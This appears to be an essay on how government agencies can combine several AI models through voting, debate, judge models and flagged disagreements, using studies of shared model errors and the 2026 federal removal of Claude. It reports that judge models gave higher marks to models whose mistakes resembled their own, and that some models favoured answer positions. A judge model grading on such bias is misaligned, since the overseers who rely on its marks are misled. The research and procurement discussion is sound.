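In a debate, two models argue for different answers and criticise each other's arguments before a person or a judge model decides. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. An official who reads the exchange may find an objection she would not have thought of. But if both models treat the same false claim as true, neither is likely to challenge it.

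In the last design, software compares the models' answers and, if they differ, sends the case to a person to decide. A difference shows that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. The software will not flag a mistake that every model makes.

Engineers have used this design for decades. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two separately written control programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, the system that controlled the flaps and slats disconnected if two programs differed by too much, and the crew had backup procedures for landing without it. Both systems worked because stopping was safe. An agency can usually delay a briefing for a day without harm, but a claimant may not be able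 to wait for a payment. The agency therefore has to decide in advance what happens while a person investigates a disagreement.

### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions written with law students and specialists. On the 305 questions with four options and one correct answer, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored lower, at 0.843, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

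In Manrique and colleagues' study, a majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models. The average model scored about 0.75, so an agency that picked a model at random would have gained nearly ten points on average by voting instead. The study concludes that majority voting does not help, which is true for an agency that already knows which model is best. Command R, which was right 58 percent of the time, had the same weight in the vote as Gemini, so a vote among the four strongest models might have come out differently.

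Shared errors greatly reduced the panel's accuracy. If 15 models of that average accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The ensemble in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation looked so good because its scores started with independent errors.

The 98.4 percent figure can't show how much real knowledge was lost in the vote. Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the collective "knows" the answer and voting fails to recover it, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer on 98.7 percent of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

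Some of the shared failures came from the exam. One question had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that the researchers think was too recent for the models' training data. Supplying these documents would have helped more with those three questions than adding a sixteenth model.

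The models grouped by ability more than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make similar errors, but it is weaker evidence because the grouping also reflects agreement on correct answers.

A panel's vote sometimes outperforms every one of its members, as it did when 21 AI judges labelled products for online shops. An agency would have to find out from its own work whether to expect the same result.

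### Programs written by people who never met

Long before language models, a famous experiment contradicted the idea that people working separately make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program, from the same specification, that would use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They warned the students not to discuss the work. They accepted 27 programs, each of which had passed 200 tests, and ran them all on a million random inputs.

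If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input would be

Pr(two or more fail) = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

where *P*₀ is the chance that none fails, found by multiplying together every program's chance of success, and *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. For these programs that works out at about 127 joint failures in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once.

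Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes without needing to copy each other, because parts of the problem were hard in the same way for everybody. One task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

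Even so, voting would have helped a lot. Knight and Leveson's counts make it possible to work out how a system of three programs, chosen at random from the 27, would have done:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Two or more of three programs, as observed | about 37 |
| Two or more of three programs, if independent | about 1 |

Shared faults removed most of the benefit predicted in theory, but the voting system was still about 19 times more reliable than the average program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so no vote could have beaten them, but the acceptance test did not show which six they were. As in the Colombian test, a vote is most useful to someone who can't identify the best member.

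Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from five companies. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of joint failures expected from independent programs with the actual number. These were 6 and 426 in Pascal, 57 and 424 in Python, and 6 and 424 in Rust. In Pascal and Rust, the programs failed together about 70 times as often as expected, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The three actual figures are so close that programs in different languages may well have failed on the same inputs. But the agents' programs failed less often than the students' did, so the strongest criticism a buyer could make is that using agents from five companies added much less safety than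 it appeared to.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

An official who sees the same answer several times will trust it more. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether that trust is justified. In a graduate course, 53 students ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times on each of their questions from a difficult science test and a mathematics competition. Most of the study therefore concerns how often a single model repeats its own answer. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

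Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 on the science questions were more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for confirming correct ones. In 77 percent of its results, at least 80 percent of runs gave the same answer, but that answer was right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for its majority answers overall. Where agreement was weaker, the majority answer was right only about a third of the time.

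Ding then ran a small check on whether different companies' models share confident errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14, or 71 percent, compared with 38 percent expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. A few of the answer keys may also be wrong.

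Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the subject. The GPT models seldom chose option D, whatever it contained, and their answers often changed when Ding reordered the options. An agency that asks several models to choose among policies should shuffle the options.

GPT-4.1 got about half of these difficult questions wrong, so agreed answers to routine questions should be wrong much less often. Ding also found that stopping the repeated runs once a consensus appeared reduced their number by 60 percent without increasing errors. An agency could similarly spend most of its checking time on disputed answers, but it would also need to check a random sample of the agreed ones to learn how often its models were wrong together.

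Retraining models on the same data has a limit, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes mathematically for models that sort people into two groups, such as accepted and rejected. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and training several models can reduce the risk that they all make these errors. Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified applicants. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on it may then reject such applicants. Five times as much data would cut that chance to 0.7 percent, but training more models on the original dataset would not change it.

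### When one model judges the others

A judge model from another company can still be biased. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41. The preference extended beyond models from the same family. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

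Judge models do much better when they have a reliable reference to mark against. For the free-text part of the Colombian exam, two judge models compared each answer with one that a legal expert had approved. Their ranking of the models closely matched that of experts who marked a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Ranking models correctly is easier than marking every answer correctly. Still, the result suggests that an agency can let a model check briefings against a list that an official wrote, but should be wary of asking it which briefing is best.

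Models did not respond to one another in the Colombian exam or Ding's audit, so both offer only indirect evidence about debate. Debate could have helped on 205 of the exam's 305 multiple-choice questions, because some models answered them correctly and others did not. Where all the models chose the same wrong option, they would have had no disagreement to debate.

### A procedure an agency could follow

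An agency that wants a panel to improve its judgement could work as follows:

1. Collect past cases whose right answers are now known, and run candidate models on them.
2. Choose the most accurate model, then add the one that catches most of its mistakes.
3. Have an official write down the causes, options and affected groups before reading any model's answer.
4. Give each model the same documents and neutral instructions, in separate sessions.
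5. List each answer's claims, sources and options, and what it leaves out.
6. Send the differences to a named official who has the authority to hold the document back.
7. Record each model's exact version, the date, the system prompt, the documents and how the official settled each difference.

A second model that exposes more of the first model's errors can also give staff more cases to review, and a supplier's accuracy figures don't show either effect. Suppose an agency tests three models on 200 yes-or-no cases. Model A is wrong on 20. Model B is wrong on 24, including 12 that A also got wrong. Model C is wrong on 30 but shares only five errors with A. Comparing A's answers with B's would expose eight of A's 20 mistakes, while comparing them with C's would expose 15. C is therefore the better check, although it is the least accurate of the three. But staff would have to review the 40 cases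 on which A and C disagree, compared with only 20 for A and B. If they can't review 40 cases properly, B may be the better choice.

Twenty mistakes are little evidence for such a decision, so the agency should add new cases as their outcomes become known. It should prefer recent cases, which are less likely to be in the models' training data, and repeat the test when a supplier changes its model.

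Recording sources matters because three briefings that cite the same study contain only one piece of evidence, and because models' citations are unreliable. Only about half of the legal provisions cited in the Colombian answers were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

Omissions are the hardest item to record, because comparing the models' answers reveals an omission only when at least one model included the missing point. To find what all the models missed, an official needs another source, such as their own list, the complaints file or a call to someone the policy affects.

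### A briefing on school breakfasts

Suppose an education ministry wants a briefing on whether to offer free breakfasts in primary schools. An official first lists the considerations she can think of: hunger, lateness, cost and stigma. The ministry then gives the same file to models from three companies.

The answers from models A and B both state that a pilot scheme improved attendance, but A's gives the gain as 8 percent and B's as 3 percent. The official opens the evaluation and finds a mistake, because the 8 percent applies only to pupils who had often been absent. Both answers cite the same evaluation, so she counts their agreement that attendance rose as one finding. Model C's answer includes food vouchers for families, which neither of the others mentions, and she adds them to the options.

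None of the three models' answers mentions how the children get to school. When the official calls two rural head teachers, one tells her that the school bus arrives ten minutes before lessons, after breakfast would have ended. Because all three models missed this, the software had no disagreement to flag. The official learns of it only because the procedure requires her to consult people outside the panel, and the final briefing includes the cost of earlier buses.

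Running the three models would cost the ministry very little. Companies bill by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. If the file has 60,000 tokens, each answer has 3,000, and the price is $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each model would cost 37.5 cents and all three about $1.13. Ten times as much text would cost about $11.

Staff time is the main expense. The official might need an hour for her own list, two hours to record the answers, three to check differences and make calls, and half an hour for the log. At $70 an hour, those six and a half hours cost $455. Checking 200 past cases at 15 minutes each would add 50 hours, or $3,500, before the panel began work. These figures are invented, but their proportions are probably realistic, which is a reason to use panels for decisions that affect many people rather than for every memo. A ministry that cut the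 checking to save money would lose most of the procedure's benefit.

### What the removal of Claude showed

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using products from the AI supplier Anthropic, with six months to phase out existing uses. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the GSA took Claude off its USAi platform and main purchasing schedule. The health department, which had given Claude to all its staff the previous December, moved at once to switch it off.

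How much this hurt an agency depended on which other models it had. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, already ran on several companies' models, and thousands of staff used it for drafting, summaries and translation. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* cites a source who knew the system as saying the order had proved the department right to use more than one model. NASA listed only Claude for two chatbots, a pilot at one centre and a planned tool at another, and it was unclear whether either had a replacement ready. NASA said it would meet the deadline.

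The comparison favours the State Department, but NASA had less to lose because neither tool was in full use. Agencies could also cope by switching between separate products instead of having several suppliers in one, as the Treasury did when it moved about 100 software engineers from Claude to tools from OpenAI and Google. Its spokesman said the change had gone easily.

StateChat kept running, but perhaps not as well. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*, citing Reuters, reports that the department replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, which was already outdated. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1's confident answers to hard science questions were wrong nearly half the time, though Claude models made confident errors too. Staff who had been getting first drafts from Claude now got them from GPT-4.1, which may have framed them differently.

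A spare supplier provides continuity, but it adds epistemic diversity only if somebody compares the two models' answers and the models make different mistakes. A diplomat who asks StateChat one question and reads one answer has no second opinion, however many models the tool contains. Continuity and diversity can even conflict, because the easiest spare to switch to is one that behaves just like the main model. An agency that wants both should choose the spare by testing it on past cases and then use it regularly as a check on the main model, which would also show whether the spare works before an emergency.

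The order reduced variety across the government as well. About half of the 20 agency AI inventories that FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and all those agencies lost that option in the same week. Several turned to OpenAI, so their work probably depended on fewer models than before.

### The court rulings

The legal dispute was still open in November 2026. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and on August 27 a federal court in California set aside one of the labels. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found that this label was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

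On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. On November 18 the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Meanwhile, defence contractors must keep Claude out of the work the order covers.

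The ruling could make companies' models more alike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government might now use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Suppliers would then have a reason to drop any restriction that their competitors lacked. Safety filters are among the biggest differences between companies' models, so government buyers could use several suppliers and still get much the same rules from each. This is only a possibility, because the case concerned one company and defence purchases.

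### Buying from several suppliers

MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that civilian agencies, by contrast, can buy Claude again, with discounted usage-based prices replacing the earlier $1 offer. OpenAI's deal, like the new Claude one, has no minimum order, and it charges no platform fee, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (2026). An agency can therefore keep both companies' models available and pay only for what it uses, which removes most of the financial argument against having a backup supplier or a small panel of models.

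Analysts cited in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* warn that paying by use makes costs hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. A panel that sends every question to three models would roughly triple the bill, so an agency should set rules for when to use it.

Neither deal requires anyone to use two suppliers. In October the health department announced that it intended to buy Claude models through a contract without competing bids, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The contract would not stop the department from using other models. Because the department had to switch Claude off for its whole staff in February, it would be sensible to write a tested replacement into the plan.

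In Computer Weekly's *How to make AI work for Britain*, Alan Brown, a professor of digital economy, proposes that government "consolidate demand, diversify supply". He argues that departments waste money by separately working out how to summarise cases, sort requests or extract facts from documents. He would have them agree on the requirement and how to measure it, then choose their own products. To keep several suppliers in the market, he would give open-weight models credit for the flexibility they preserve and design contracts that smaller companies can win. He also wants each large buyer to have a few people with the technical knowledge to challenge a supplier and the authority to refuse.

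Brown's proposal deals well with his main worry, that departments will become locked in to one supplier, but it could reduce variety in another way. He expects three or four suppliers to learn quickly from a shared specification what "good" looks like and to compete on it. If the specification rewards one standard answer, they will compete to give that answer, and departments that buy from different companies will get much the same advice.

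Departments could avoid some of this by pooling their past cases as well as their requirements. A tender could score each model on accuracy, security and how many of the current model's mistakes it would have caught in those cases. A smaller company could then win a contract to provide second opinions even if its model was slightly less accurate overall. A model that closely imitated the market leader's would do this job badly because it would tend to make the same mistakes.
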